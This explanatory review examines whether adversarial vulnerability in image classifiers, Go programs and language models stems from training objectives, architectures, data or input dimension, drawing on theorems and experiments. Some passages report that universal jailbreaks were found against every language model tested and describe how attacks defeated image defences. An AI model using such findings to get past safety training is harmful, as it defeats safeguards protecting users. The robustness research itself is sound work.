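# Are adversarial vulnerabilities caused by training objectives or by architectures?

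## The question and what would answer it

Adversarial vulnerability is the tendency of an AI system that does well on ordinary inputs to fail on inputs chosen to make it fail. Researchers have studied it most in image classifiers, which are programs that assign a picture to a category such as "cat". An attacker can alter a picture so slightly that a person doesn't notice, but the classifier gives a wrong answer. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. Game-playing programs and language models have the same kind of weakness. After more than a decade of work, researchers still don't agree on the cause. Some attribute it to the architecture, meaning the network's layers and the connections between them. Others attribute it to the training objective, meaning the quantity that training minimises and the examples over which it is averaged.

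*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports that a standard image classifier correctly labels 94.78% of the test pictures in CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten categories. It labels none correctly when an attacker can shift each colour value by up to 8 steps on a scale of 255.

KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public, plays far above the best humans. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program purely to beat it. The second program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings, even though it loses to human amateurs.

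After the main training, developers of language models add safety training, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to comply anyway. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests these safeguards and reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it found universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request, in every system it examined. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), the non-profit FAR.AI compared four leading models under identical conditions and found that the cost of a reliable jailbreak differed more than a hundredfold. For two of them, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, it found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000.

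### Networks, losses and attacks

A neural network is a function f with many adjustable values, called weights. The architecture fixes the form of the function, and training sets the weights. For an input x with correct label y, the loss function is small when f(x) gives y a high probability and large otherwise. An optimiser, nearly always some version of gradient descent, adjusts the weights step by step to lower the average loss.

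Many settings of the weights fit the same training data equally well but behave differently on other inputs. Inductive bias is the tendency of an architecture or a training method to favour some of these settings over others. Convolutional networks (CNNs) and vision transformers (ViTs) have different inductive biases. Each convolutional layer in a CNN combines information from neighbouring positions only, while a ViT splits a picture into patches and combines information across all of them. The optimiser also has a bias, usually called implicit bias.

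An attack on a classifier uses the gradient of the loss, as training does, but it keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels to raise the loss. In the standard method, projected gradient descent, the attacker repeatedly changes the picture by a small step and, if the total change exceeds a set limit, brings it back within that limit. The limit usually applies to either the largest change to any single value or the overall (Euclidean) length of the change.

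Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier gets right under every permitted change. Nobody can search all permitted changes, so in practice researchers run the strongest attacks they have and count the inputs that are still classified correctly. Salvatore and colleagues point out that a measured value is therefore an upper bound, which a better attack may lower. The attack success rate is the share of initially correct answers that an attack turns into errors. Robust accuracy equals ordinary accuracy times one minus the attack success rate, so one architecture can have higher robust accuracy than another just because it is better at the ordinary task.

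### Average case and worst case

The central distinction is between two objectives:

- ordinary: minimise the average, over examples (x, y), of loss(f(x), y)
- robust: minimise the average, over examples (x, y), of the maximum, over permitted changes d, of loss(f(x + d), y)

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, built their method on the robust version. Adversarial training alternates between the attacker's problem, which is the inner maximum, and the trainer's problem, which is the outer minimum. It attacks the current network, updates the weights on the attacked inputs, and repeats. If the robust average gets close to zero, almost no input has a permitted change that fools the network. A low ordinary average doesn't guarantee this, because the altered inputs hardly ever occur in the data and so barely affect it. After ordinary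 training on handwritten digits, one of their networks read 99.2% of test digits correctly, but only 6.4% after a single-gradient-step attack.

The ordinary training objective does not require fragility. Where the categories lie far enough apart, a network that correctly classifies every picture and its whole neighbourhood can reach an ordinary loss as low as a fragile network's. The objective does not determine how the network behaves between the data points, and most of the disagreement is about what does.

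Go programs like KataGo learn by playing against themselves, so their ordinary goal is to beat themselves, while the robust goal is to hold up against every possible opponent. Exploitability measures how much a strategy loses to the opponent best suited to beat it, compared with optimal play. Nobody can compute it exactly for Go, which has around 10^172 possible positions, but any attacker that wins reliably gives a lower bound. Idealised versions of self-play provably converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but Wang and colleagues note that practical versions may fail to converge in games with cycles, like rock-paper-scissors. Their own result is such a cycle, in which the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the attacker.

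For a language model, the ordinary goal of safety training is to refuse the harmful prompts in a training sample, while the robust goal is to refuse every harmful request, however it is worded. The set of permitted changes to a prompt has no precise definition, because a rewritten prompt may share no words with the original and still mean the same thing.

### The first explanations

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples and found that they transfer, meaning that an image altered to fool one network often fools another. In one experiment, they split a set of handwritten digits into two halves and trained small networks on each. They then altered digits to fool one network and enlarged the changes to a fixed size. These digits caused an error rate of 98% in a network with different layer widths trained on the same half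 of the data. The error rate was 43% in a network with the same widths trained on the other half, compared with 2.7% for random noise of equal size. Sharing the data therefore mattered more than sharing the widths, but the networks were all similar, so the comparison provides little evidence about larger differences in design.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that deep networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, not too erratic as many had suspected. A single linear unit multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker moves every input by a tiny amount ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, the sum shifts by εmn, where m is the average magnitude of the weights. With 784 pixels and ε = 0.25, the shift is 196m. Changes with random signs would mostly cancel, leaving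 a shift of roughly 7m if the weights are of similar size. A linear classifier that told 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate had a 99% error rate under this attack.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" gives both explanations that later work has debated. It attributes the vulnerability to architecture, since engineers choose near-linear components because they are easy to train. It also notes that ordinary training does not specify resistance to attack, and that a deep network with enough units can at least represent a resistant function. Radial basis function networks, which respond only near a stored point, were an early architectural comparison. A shallow one still misclassified 55.4% of attacked digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%. Deeper versions with enough of this local response to resist attack could not fit even the training data well.

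Later measurements count against the linear account as a description of deep networks. A common kind of deep network is exactly linear within small regions of input space, and *Explaining and Harnessing* suggests that an image and its adversarial version should lie in the same region. But *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the path between them crosses many regions, more than a path in a random direction does. This refutes the strict assumption that the network is exactly linear between the two images. A function with many linear pieces can still be nearly linear overall, and the arithmetic for truly linear classifiers still holds.

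### What could be responsible

Six candidates recur in the literature:

- Network design, for instance near-linear components, or layers that see only neighbouring positions.
- Network size. Separating whole neighbourhoods of points can take a more intricate boundary than separating the points themselves, and a small network may be unable to draw it.
- The loss, including whether it contains the inner maximum.
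- The data distribution, which may contain non-robust features, patterns that predict the label but that a small change can reverse.
- The optimiser, which may steer towards fragile solutions when sturdier ones fit equally well.
- High input dimension: the more values an input has, the more places an attacker has to make small changes.

Input dimension is a third factor, separate from the objective and the architecture. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, isolated it by shrinking the same photographs to four resolutions, from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels, and training 192 networks of four designs, with and without defences. Attacks became easier as resolution rose. For one convolutional network with a compression step as its defence, the mean squared change per value needed to fool it on 90% of the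 pictures of vegetable seeds fell from 2.94 × 10⁻⁵ to 6.63 × 10⁻⁶. Whether this counts as easier depends on the measure, because the larger pictures have 39 times as many values and the total length of the change roughly tripled. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the effect comes from geometry and data or from the architectures.

People use the word "objective" for three things: the loss formula, the data that training averages over, and what the designers wanted. In the third sense, every adversarial example is evidence of a misspecified objective, one whose best solution is not what the designers wanted, so the claim that objectives cause vulnerability is nearly true by definition. Claims that use the other two senses can be tested, but the two are hard to separate. For example, adversarial training applies the usual loss formula to inputs chosen by an attacker, which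 can be described as either a new loss that contains a maximum or new data.

Causes can also interact. Mądry and colleagues trained digit classifiers of increasing size on both the ordinary and the robust objective. The small networks learned the ordinary task well, but under the robust objective with a strong attacker they gave the same answer for every picture. Larger networks of the same design learned to resist the attacks. An experiment on the small networks alone would suggest that changing the objective achieves nothing, and one that varied only the objective in large networks would miss the role of size. When the effect of one factor depends on another, there is no general way to assign each a percentage of the vulnerability.

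### Changing one factor and attacking afresh

The most informative experiments change one factor, hold the rest as fixed as possible, and attack the new system from scratch. The failure may disappear, change form, or persist but take more effort to find. If it disappears when only the architecture changes, the old architecture was part of the cause under those training conditions. If it persists, the old architecture was not necessary for it, but that alone does not show that the objective caused it, since the two systems still share an optimiser, an input format and much else. A failure that has only become harder to find is the easiest result to mistake for a fix. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the time needed to jailbreak some language models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months, but that every model tested could still be jailbroken.

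Attacking afresh means using an adaptive attack, developed against the changed system. An old attack may fail only because it was fitted to the old system. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, found that an existing attacker won 0% of its games against a hardened version of KataGo, but 92% after further training against that version. In vision, the usual problem is gradient masking, where a defence leaves the adversarial examples in place but disrupts the gradients that attackers use to find them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) found that seven of the nine defences it examined from a leading machine-learning conference relied on a form of gradient masking.

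A more recent defence, Ensemble Everything Everywhere, bears directly on architecture because it changes how a network processes a picture and uses no adversarial training. It feeds in noisy copies at several resolutions, takes predictions from several layers, and merges them with a special voting rule. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) first ran AutoAttack, a standard battery of attacks, and measured 61.8% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. That result alone would have suggested a large gain from the design. But they suspected that the voting rule was masking gradients, so they replaced it with a plain average, built adversarial examples against this simplified copy, and tried those on the real defence. Robust accuracy fell to 32.6%. Averaging the gradient over many random draws of the noise lowered it to 27.5%,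 and further tuning lowered it to about 11%.

Attacks can also contain errors. The first version of that evaluation had a bug that let the changes to the pictures reach ten times the permitted size. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's two inventors, found it. For the corrected figures, Zhang and colleagues saved the altered pictures to disk and tested them with a separate program.

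## What proofs and simple mathematical models show

A proof about robustness covers every permitted attack, so no stronger attack can overturn it later, but it applies only to data and networks simple enough to analyse. Mathematicians have traced adversarial vulnerability to the objective, the optimiser, the network and the number of input values, each time under different assumptions. How much each result explains about real classifiers depends mostly on whether real data meet those assumptions.

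### A task where accuracy requires fragility

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a task in which the most accurate classifier must be vulnerable to adversarial attack. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal chance. Each input has one strong feature, which equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. It also has many weak features, each a random number with variance 1 and a mean close to zero that has the same sign as y.

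Suppose there are 900 weak features, each with mean 0.1y. The sign of any one matches the label only 54% of the time. Their average also has mean 0.1y, but its standard deviation is 1/√900, or about 0.033. The mean is therefore three standard deviations from zero, so the sign of the average is right 99.9% of the time. A classifier that minimises ordinary error will rely on this average, because the strong feature alone is right only 95% of the time.

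An attacker who can shift every value by up to 0.2 can move each weak feature that far against the label. This changes the mean of the average from 0.1y to −0.1y, and accuracy falls from 99.9% to about 0.1%. The same shift lowers a strong feature of +1 to 0.8, which is still positive, so a classifier that uses only the strong feature keeps its 95% accuracy.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that this limit applies to every classifier, whatever its design. If a classifier's ordinary error is δ, its robust accuracy is at most 19δ, so 99% ordinary accuracy allows at most 19% robust accuracy. The factor of 19 is 95/5, because the strong feature points to the right label in 95% of ordinary inputs and the wrong one in 5%. A very accurate classifier has to rely on the weak features in that 5%. An attacked input looks just like one of those cases, with the strong feature pointing to one label and the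 weak features to the other, so the classifier relies on the weak features again and is wrong. More data doesn't help, since the bound holds even for a classifier built with exact knowledge of the distribution.

In a second theorem, the model is always a standard linear classifier and only the loss changes. The weak features are slightly stronger than in the first theorem (a mean of at least 0.133 if there are 900). Minimising the ordinary loss gives over 99% ordinary accuracy but under 1% robust accuracy, while minimising the worst-case loss gives 95% on both, for any shift smaller than 1. In this task, the ordinary loss is the wrong objective for anyone who cares about attacks, and changing the architecture can't fix that.

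Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern in handwritten digits, where an ordinary linear classifier gave weight even to weakly predictive pixels. Training the same kind of classifier on only the more predictive pixels made it robust without adversarial training, though somewhat less accurate. But there are two objections to applying the theorem to images.

The first comes from *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018), which argues that the attack does not produce proper adversarial examples under its own definition. The arithmetic above helps show why one might object. After the shift, the 900 weak features favour the wrong label so heavily that, for a typical input, someone who knew the exact distribution would bet on that label at odds of more than three million to one. By contrast, an altered picture of a cat still looks like a cat to people.

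The other objection is about the data. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) reports that in standard image collections, pictures from different categories so rarely lie close together that the test sets contain no such pairs. A classifier could then be both accurate and robust, and the paper concludes that the trade-off on image tasks is "not intrinsic". Tsipras and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection, arguing that even if such a classifier exists, the leading models might still get their accuracy from fragile features. The question is then whether training finds such a classifier.

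### How gradient descent can end at the fragile network

*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) proves that, for certain data, training arrives at a fragile network even though a robust one of the same design exists. The networks have two layers. Each neuron in the first layer computes a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, called the bias, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise, a rule called ReLU. The second layer takes a weighted sum of the neurons' outputs, and the sign of that sum is the predicted label.

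The proof uses an earlier result about implicit bias. The usual classification losses never quite reach zero, so once the network labels every training example correctly, the weights keep growing and the loss keeps shrinking, while the proportions between the weights converge. The earlier result shows that these limiting proportions satisfy the first-order (KKT) conditions for the problem of finding the smallest weights that give an output of at least 1 on every positive example and at most −1 on every negative one. For a linear classifier, solving this problem also puts the boundary as far as possible from the data, which is good for robustness. With two layers, the smallest weights may not give the most distant boundary.

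An example from the proof shows how. Take 3,072 training inputs with 3,072 values each, where input number j has the value √3072 (about 55) in position j and zero everywhere else. The first half have label +1 and the rest −1. Build two networks with one neuron per input:

- In the sturdy network, each neuron has a negative bias. It outputs 1 on its own input, and on every other input it stays well below the point where it would switch on.
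- The fragile network has weights half as large and no biases. Each neuron again outputs 1 on its own input, but on every other input it sits exactly at the switching point.

Both networks give every training example an output of exactly +1 or −1. To flip the sturdy network's answer, an attacker needs a change of length √3072/2, or about 28. Against the fragile network, the attacker takes a positive example and adds 0.07 to each of the 1,536 positions that belong to negative examples. This switches on all 1,536 negative neurons. Each contributes about −0.0013, so together they lower the output by 2, from +1 to −1. The whole change has a length of only 2.8, even if the inputs have a million values. Much as in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear unit, many tiny shifts in the right directions add up. Because the fragile network has smaller weights, it is the better solution to the problem that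 governs gradient descent.

The theorem itself rests on these assumptions:

- The network has two layers with ReLU, and any number of neurons.
- Training uses the exponential or logistic loss and gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and continues until the loss approaches zero.
- The training inputs all have length √d, where d is the number of values in each, and they are nearly at right angles to one another.
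- Each label has a fair share of the examples, and there are not too many examples. With inputs exactly at right angles and d = 3,072, the limit is 1,024.

Under these conditions, one fixed direction of change flips the label of every training example. When the number of examples is proportional to d and the inputs are almost at right angles to each other, the length of the change needed stays below a constant as d grows, while the robust network withstands changes whose length grows like √d. The direction depends only on the training data, so the same change fools all such networks, whatever their width or starting weights. That fits Szegedy and colleagues' finding that their altered digits also fooled a network with different layer widths trained on the same data.

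CIFAR-10 breaks several of these assumptions, since it has 50,000 training pictures and photographs are not at right angles to one another. Vardi and colleagues tested part of this gap by training networks on up to d^1.5 random artificial examples, with d between 100 and 1,000. The change that flipped a network's output remained far shorter than √d. With d examples, varying the width from 100 to 8,000 neurons made almost no difference to the length of that change. The theorem also covers only training examples. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) removes that limit and the one on the size of the data set, but assumes that the data form clusters whose centres are far apart and nearly at right angles. Gradient flow then leads to a network that labels new examples well but is still fragile on them, however many spare neurons it has.

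### Changing the labels or the neurons

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) showed in *Feature Averaging* what the fragile network learns on similar data, in which several clusters share each label. They proved that ordinary gradient descent, started from very small weights, pulls every neuron towards the average of all the cluster centres with the same label. A network with one neuron per cluster would be much more robust. With k clusters, the averaging network fails under input changes about √k times smaller than a robust network can withstand, ignoring constants, which is a factor of about three for ten clusters and ten for a hundred.

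Li and colleagues then trained the network to predict which cluster each example belonged to, and converted its output into +1 or −1 only after training. Gradient descent now produced separate neurons for each cluster, and robustness reached the best possible level up to a constant factor. The network was again a two-layer ReLU network with a similar number of neurons, though with one output per cluster. The finer labels alone don't guarantee this result, because Li and colleagues also constructed a network that classifies every cluster correctly, with a loss close to zero, but is as fragile as the averaging network. Both solutions fit the new objective, but the implicit bias of gradient descent, which previously led to the fragile solution, now leads to the robust one.

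The theorem applies only when the number of input values exceeds roughly the tenth power of the number of clusters, which no image collection satisfies. Li and colleagues therefore also ran experiments. They merged the ten CIFAR-10 categories into two groups of five and trained ResNet18, a common convolutional network, once on the two group labels and once on all ten. When both versions were tested on telling the two groups apart, the one trained on ten labels was more accurate under attack. The same happened with handwritten digits, where the two groups were even and odd numbers.

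Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, kept the two labels and the loss but changed the neurons. Their polynomial ReLU multiplies the usual output by a power of the cosine of the angle between the input and the neuron's weights. A neuron that points between several clusters then responds weakly to each of them, so training is less likely to put it there. With K clusters whose centres have length 1, the averaging network fails at a change of about 1/√K, or 0.1 for a hundred clusters. The network with one direction per cluster withstands changes up to about 0.71.

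In 2024 Min and Vidal could prove these figures only for networks they had constructed by hand. They conjectured that training would find such networks, and supported this with a partial analysis and simulations on ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions. *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* (Min and Vidal, 2025) then proved that gradient flow with polynomial ReLU finds a classifier with the greatest possible robustness for data of this kind, without using adversarial examples.

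So for clustered data, changing either the labels or the neurons is enough to remove the fragility. The averaging solution appears when coarse labels, plain ReLU neurons and gradient descent are combined, so it makes no sense here to attribute the fragility to the objective or the architecture alone.

One can also change the loss formula. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) treats linear classifiers trained on the worst-case version of the logistic loss. Gradient descent then approaches the boundary with the largest margin after the attacker has moved the points. An earlier proof of this required step sizes that shrink exponentially with the square root of the input dimension.

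Real training runs may end long before they get near any of these limits. In *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026) analysed a case small enough to follow step by step: two ReLU neurons trained on two examples, at −1 and +1 on a line. The most robust decision boundary is at 0, and gradient descent approaches it very slowly. The boundary's position is a fraction whose numerator converges to a constant set by the starting weights, while its denominator grows only logarithmically with the number of steps. Halving the remaining distance therefore means squaring the number of steps, from a thousand to a million, and halving it again takes a trillion. Smorodinsky and colleagues think it highly unlikely that larger networks converge faster, though their proof does not cover them.

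Slow convergence also weakens the case against gradient descent, because the fragile network in Vardi and colleagues' theorem is a limit too, which training only approaches. To get close to it in their experiments, they had to keep raising the learning rate until the loss fell below 10⁻³⁰. Li and colleagues' result on averaging is stronger here because it holds after a finite number of steps.

### Networks that have learned nothing

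If a network is fragile before training, the training objective did not cause the fragility. Several proofs establish such fragility in networks whose weights are still random. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, trace this work to a 2020 proof for fully connected networks, in which every neuron receives every value from the layer before. That proof required each layer to be narrower than the last, and later proofs dropped this condition. A 2025 proof covered convolutional networks, but the input change it used was larger than necessary, and it gave no method for finding that change.

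Daniely and Mehalel proved that, for a given input, a single gradient step of bounded length has at least a 95% chance of flipping the answer of a convolutional network with random weights. The bound depends on the network's depth and activation function but not on the number of input values, so for large inputs the step is a tiny fraction of the input's length, which is about 55 for an input of 3,072 values close to +1 or −1. The bound could not be much smaller, because even a single linear unit with random weights needs a change of about the bound's size to flip its answer.

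The argument uses three bounds. With high probability, the absolute value of the network's output is at most some constant a. The gradient at the input has a length of at least some constant C. Within a distance of 2a/C of the input, the gradient changes by at most C/3, so the output's slope along the original gradient direction stays at least 2C/3. An attacker who follows the gradient over that distance therefore changes the output by at least 2a/C × 2C/3 = 4a/3, which is more than a, so the sign flips.

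The proof assumes a fixed number of layers, widths that do not grow much from one layer to the next, and a smooth activation function, which excludes plain ReLU. Under these assumptions, it supports one part of Goodfellow and colleagues' account, that a network is easy to fool if it behaves almost linearly around its inputs. It gives little support to the idea that some architectures are much more vulnerable than others, since convolutional and fully connected networks turn out to be about equally fragile.

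The random-weight theorems have limited bearing on trained networks. As Vardi and colleagues point out, training changes the weights and may not preserve the properties of a random network. A random network also assigns labels by chance, with outputs near zero, so it is unsurprising that a small change to the input flips the output's sign. A trained classifier has large outputs on its training data and should be harder to move across the decision boundary. The theorems do establish that gradient descent starts from a fragile network, so any robustness has to come from training.

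### Geometry in high dimensions

Another family of proofs does not depend on a network or training. These proofs use concentration of measure, which means that in a space with many dimensions, almost all of the volume lies close to the surface of any region that fills half the space. If a classifier divides such a space into regions, most points are near a boundary, whatever the shape of the regions.

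Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues review these arguments and restate a theorem that Shafahi and co-workers published in 2019. Treat a picture as a point in a cube with one axis for each of its n values, scaled from 0 to 1. Suppose that the classifier assigns less than half of the cube to a category, and that the probability density of pictures in the category never exceeds U. Then a random picture from that category is either misclassified already or within distance ε of a misclassified point, with probability at least

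1 − U · e^(−πε²) / (2πε).

If the category were spread evenly over the cube, U would be 1, and the formula would give 99.3% at ε = 1. A change of length 1 is small for pictures with 3,072 values, because two random points in the cube are typically about 23 apart. In that case, no classifier could be robust, however it was designed or trained.

Real pictures, however, are far from evenly spread. Most points in the cube look like television static. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured how little of the cube a category takes up by drawing the smallest box around its pictures, with sides aligned to the directions in which the pictures vary most. For photographs of vegetable seeds at 32 by 32 pixels, the average box had a volume of about e^(−0.80n). The density inside must then be at least e^(0.80n), and with n = 3,072 the formula gives no guarantee until ε reaches about 28, which is more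 than the distance between two random points. At 96 by 96 pixels, the coefficient rose from 0.80 to 2.91, so the theorem gets weaker for larger pictures. These coefficients are rough, because the researchers made up to 100 altered copies of each photograph to have enough pictures for the calculation, but the bound fails by such a wide margin that this hardly matters.

A theorem by Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) supports the opposite possibility. They proved that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one category is confined to a region whose volume shrinks exponentially with the dimension. These pictures appear to meet that condition. A robust classifier is guaranteed only if the categories are also far enough apart, which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider generally impossible to check for real images. Concentration of measure therefore doesn't make fragility inevitable for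 photographs, but nobody has proved that fragility is avoidable.

### The law of robustness

Even when a robust classifier exists, a given network may be too small to represent it. Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved in 2021 that fitting data smoothly takes far more parameters than just fitting it. Their "law of robustness" measures smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which a network's output can change as its input moves. A low constant guarantees robustness. For example, if the output is 1 and can change by at most 0.1 per unit of distance, an attacker has to move the input by at least 10 units to bring the output to zero.

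Up to constant factors, a network with p parameters that fits n examples of d values each has a Lipschitz constant of at least √(nd/p). Fitting the data takes about n parameters, but fitting them smoothly takes about n times d. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each, so fitting them smoothly would take about 150 million parameters. With 1.5 million parameters, the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant would be ten times higher.

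In Vardi and colleagues' two-layer networks, two neurons with about 6,000 parameters are enough to correctly label 1,024 examples of 3,072 values each. Their construction of a robust network uses one neuron per example, and so about 3.1 million parameters, which is also the number of examples (n) times the number of values in each (d).

The estimate of 150 million parameters is probably far too high for real pictures. The theorem assumes that the labels contain some noise, which the network also fits, and that the inputs spread out in all d directions roughly as the concentration arguments require. In photographs, neighbouring pixels have similar colours and edges continue from one pixel to the next, so the pictures vary in far fewer than 3,072 independent ways. The estimate should use this smaller number, the effective dimension, in place of d. If it were 300, the estimate would fall to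 15 million parameters, and at 30 it would be 1.5 million. Because the estimate is proportional to the effective dimension, uncertainty about that dimension makes it hard to use the law to judge whether a particular network is large enough.

The law is consistent with Mądry and colleagues' finding that small networks could not learn to resist attacks while larger ones of the same design could. But it sets only a minimum size, and meeting that minimum does not ensure that training will find a robust network. Frei and colleagues stress that their own networks stay fragile even with many more parameters than the law requires, because gradient flow does not lead to the robust solution.

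### The same pictures at four resolutions

The concentration theorems don't apply to photographs, so the effect of input dimension has to be measured. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues' resolution experiment is the most careful attempt so far. They used three collections: 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 categories, 15,000 photographs of food in 30 categories, and 17,411 AI-generated pictures that the network had to trace to one of ten image generators. They tested four designs. Three were convolutional networks (MobileNet, EfficientNet and ResNet-50), and the fourth put a small trainable classifier on top of CLIP, a vision transformer whose weights stayed fixed. They tested each design undefended, with adversarial training, with the picture compressed first, and with noise removed from the picture first.

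For each collection and resolution, the table gives the result for the most robust of the 16 networks. The mean squared change is again the amount per value that fooled the network on 90% of the pictures, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. The last column converts this amount to the total length of the change.

| Pictures | Mean squared change, 64 × 64 | Mean squared change, 400 × 400 | Total length of the change |
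|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 6.67 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.32 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9 → 4.6 |
| Food | 3.15 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.66 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 → 5.2 |
| AI-generated | 7.11 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.28 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.9 → 1.3 |

On the larger pictures, the mean squared change per value fell by a factor of between 6 and 22, while the total length of the change rose. Which measure is fairer can be judged against a case where the extra pixels add nothing. If someone enlarged a picture by repeating each pixel, and the attacker repeated each altered pixel too, the mean squared change would stay the same and the total length would grow 6.25-fold. In the experiment the length grew only 1.3- to 2.7-fold, so attacks on the larger pictures were easier than this baseline predicts.

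More input values don't necessarily make a network easier to attack, though. A network for 400-by-400 pictures could begin by averaging each picture down to 64 by 64 and then apply the more robust small network. Averaging never increases the mean squared change, so the attacker would need at least as large a change per value as before. Such a network would lose fine detail, which would reduce its ordinary accuracy somewhat. The networks in the experiment evidently used that detail, and the attacks got easier. The effect was strongest for the AI-generated pictures, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that dimension may matter more when a classifier has to rely on weak cues. This resembles Tsipras and colleagues' task, in which each of the 900 weak features raises ordinary accuracy but also gives the attacker another feature to shift.

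The CLIP model resizes every picture to 224 by 224 pixels, so its network always received the same number of values. On food pictures, the mean squared change that fooled the undefended version still fell from 3.99 × 10⁻⁶ to 6.12 × 10⁻⁷. This suggests that the detail in the original pictures matters, not only the size of the network's input.

The experiment also compared architectures. On food images at 64 × 64 pixels, the three undefended convolutional networks were almost equally fragile, with values between 1.15 and 1.35 × 10⁻⁵. After adversarial training, their values differed eightfold, from 3.90 × 10⁻⁵ for EfficientNet to 3.16 × 10⁻⁴ for ResNet-50. Architecture therefore mattered much more here under the robust objective than under the ordinary one. No architecture was best throughout, and the ranking changed with the task. Adversarial training was more consistent, producing the most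 robust network in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and resolution.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave the cause open for two reasons. Their measurements showed that the pictures violate the assumptions of the geometric theorems, so those theorems cannot be the explanation. They also tested only deep networks trained on real pictures, so they cannot separate the effects of the data's structure from those of the networks' properties.

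### Which results conflict

These theorems don't contradict each other, because they rest on different assumptions. Frei and colleagues proved that gradient flow on clustered data leads to fragile networks, while Min and Vidal proved that it leads to robust ones with a different type of neuron. In Smorodinsky and colleagues' two-neuron example, gradient descent with ordinary ReLU neurons does approach the most robust boundary, because the data are two points on a line and the smallest weights also give the widest gap between the boundary and the data. Tsipras and colleagues proved that their linear classifier needs adversarial training to become robust, while Li and colleagues and Min and Vidal obtained robust networks without it. The weak features in Tsipras and colleagues' data overlap so much that accuracy and robustness exclude each other, whereas the clusters in the other two papers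 are far apart.

The disagreement is over which assumptions describe photographs, and some of those assumptions are incompatible. Shafahi and co-workers' bound requires a category of pictures to be spread thinly over the whole cube, which is impossible if the category is confined to an exponentially small part of it, as the box measurements suggest. If pictures from different categories are as well separated as *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* reports, Tsipras and colleagues' impossibility theorem does not apply to them, although its account of why ordinary training picks up weak features still might. The theorems on implicit bias fit separated data best, but the proofs cover only two-layer networks and clusters at or near right angles to each other.

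## Experiments that change the training data of image classifiers

Tsipras and colleagues deliberately built fragile features into their artificial task. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) tested whether photographs also contain such features in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They edited the training pictures but kept the network's architecture and loss function fixed. They concluded that common image datasets contain fragile, or "non-robust", features that are highly predictive but that people can't see. On this view, a classifier is fragile because it has learned to use real patterns in its data.

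### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. With two possible labels, y = +1 or −1:

- A feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is at least some positive number ρ.
- It is robustly useful if the average is still at least some positive number γ after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to every picture.
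- It is useful but non-robust if it is useful on unaltered pictures and the attacker can make the average negative.

In these terms, the weak features in Tsipras and colleagues' task are useful but non-robust, and the strong feature is robustly useful. Any useful feature helps lower an ordinary loss, so ordinary training does not reward the strong feature for being robust.

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) objected that this definition is empty. For every robust feature, there is a fragile function that matches it on all the real pictures, so every data set has non-robust features. The definition is informative about the data only if there is a limit on which functions count, and in practice that limit depends on what a network can learn. Ilyas and colleagues concede that their definition admits some artificial cases, such as a robust feature with useless noise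 mixed in. They base their argument on two experiments, which they say rule out those cases.

### Rebuilding pictures from a robust network's features

The first experiment tries to remove non-robust features from CIFAR-10:

1. Train a ResNet-50 by adversarial training. The attacker may make changes of total length up to 0.5, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over the picture, that is about 2 steps out of 255 per value.
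2. For each training picture, record the outputs of the network's second-to-last layer. The network's answer depends only on these numbers, so they stand for all the features it uses.
3. Take a different training picture at random and adjust its pixels by gradient descent until the network's outputs match the recorded ones.
4. Give the result the label of the picture from step 2.

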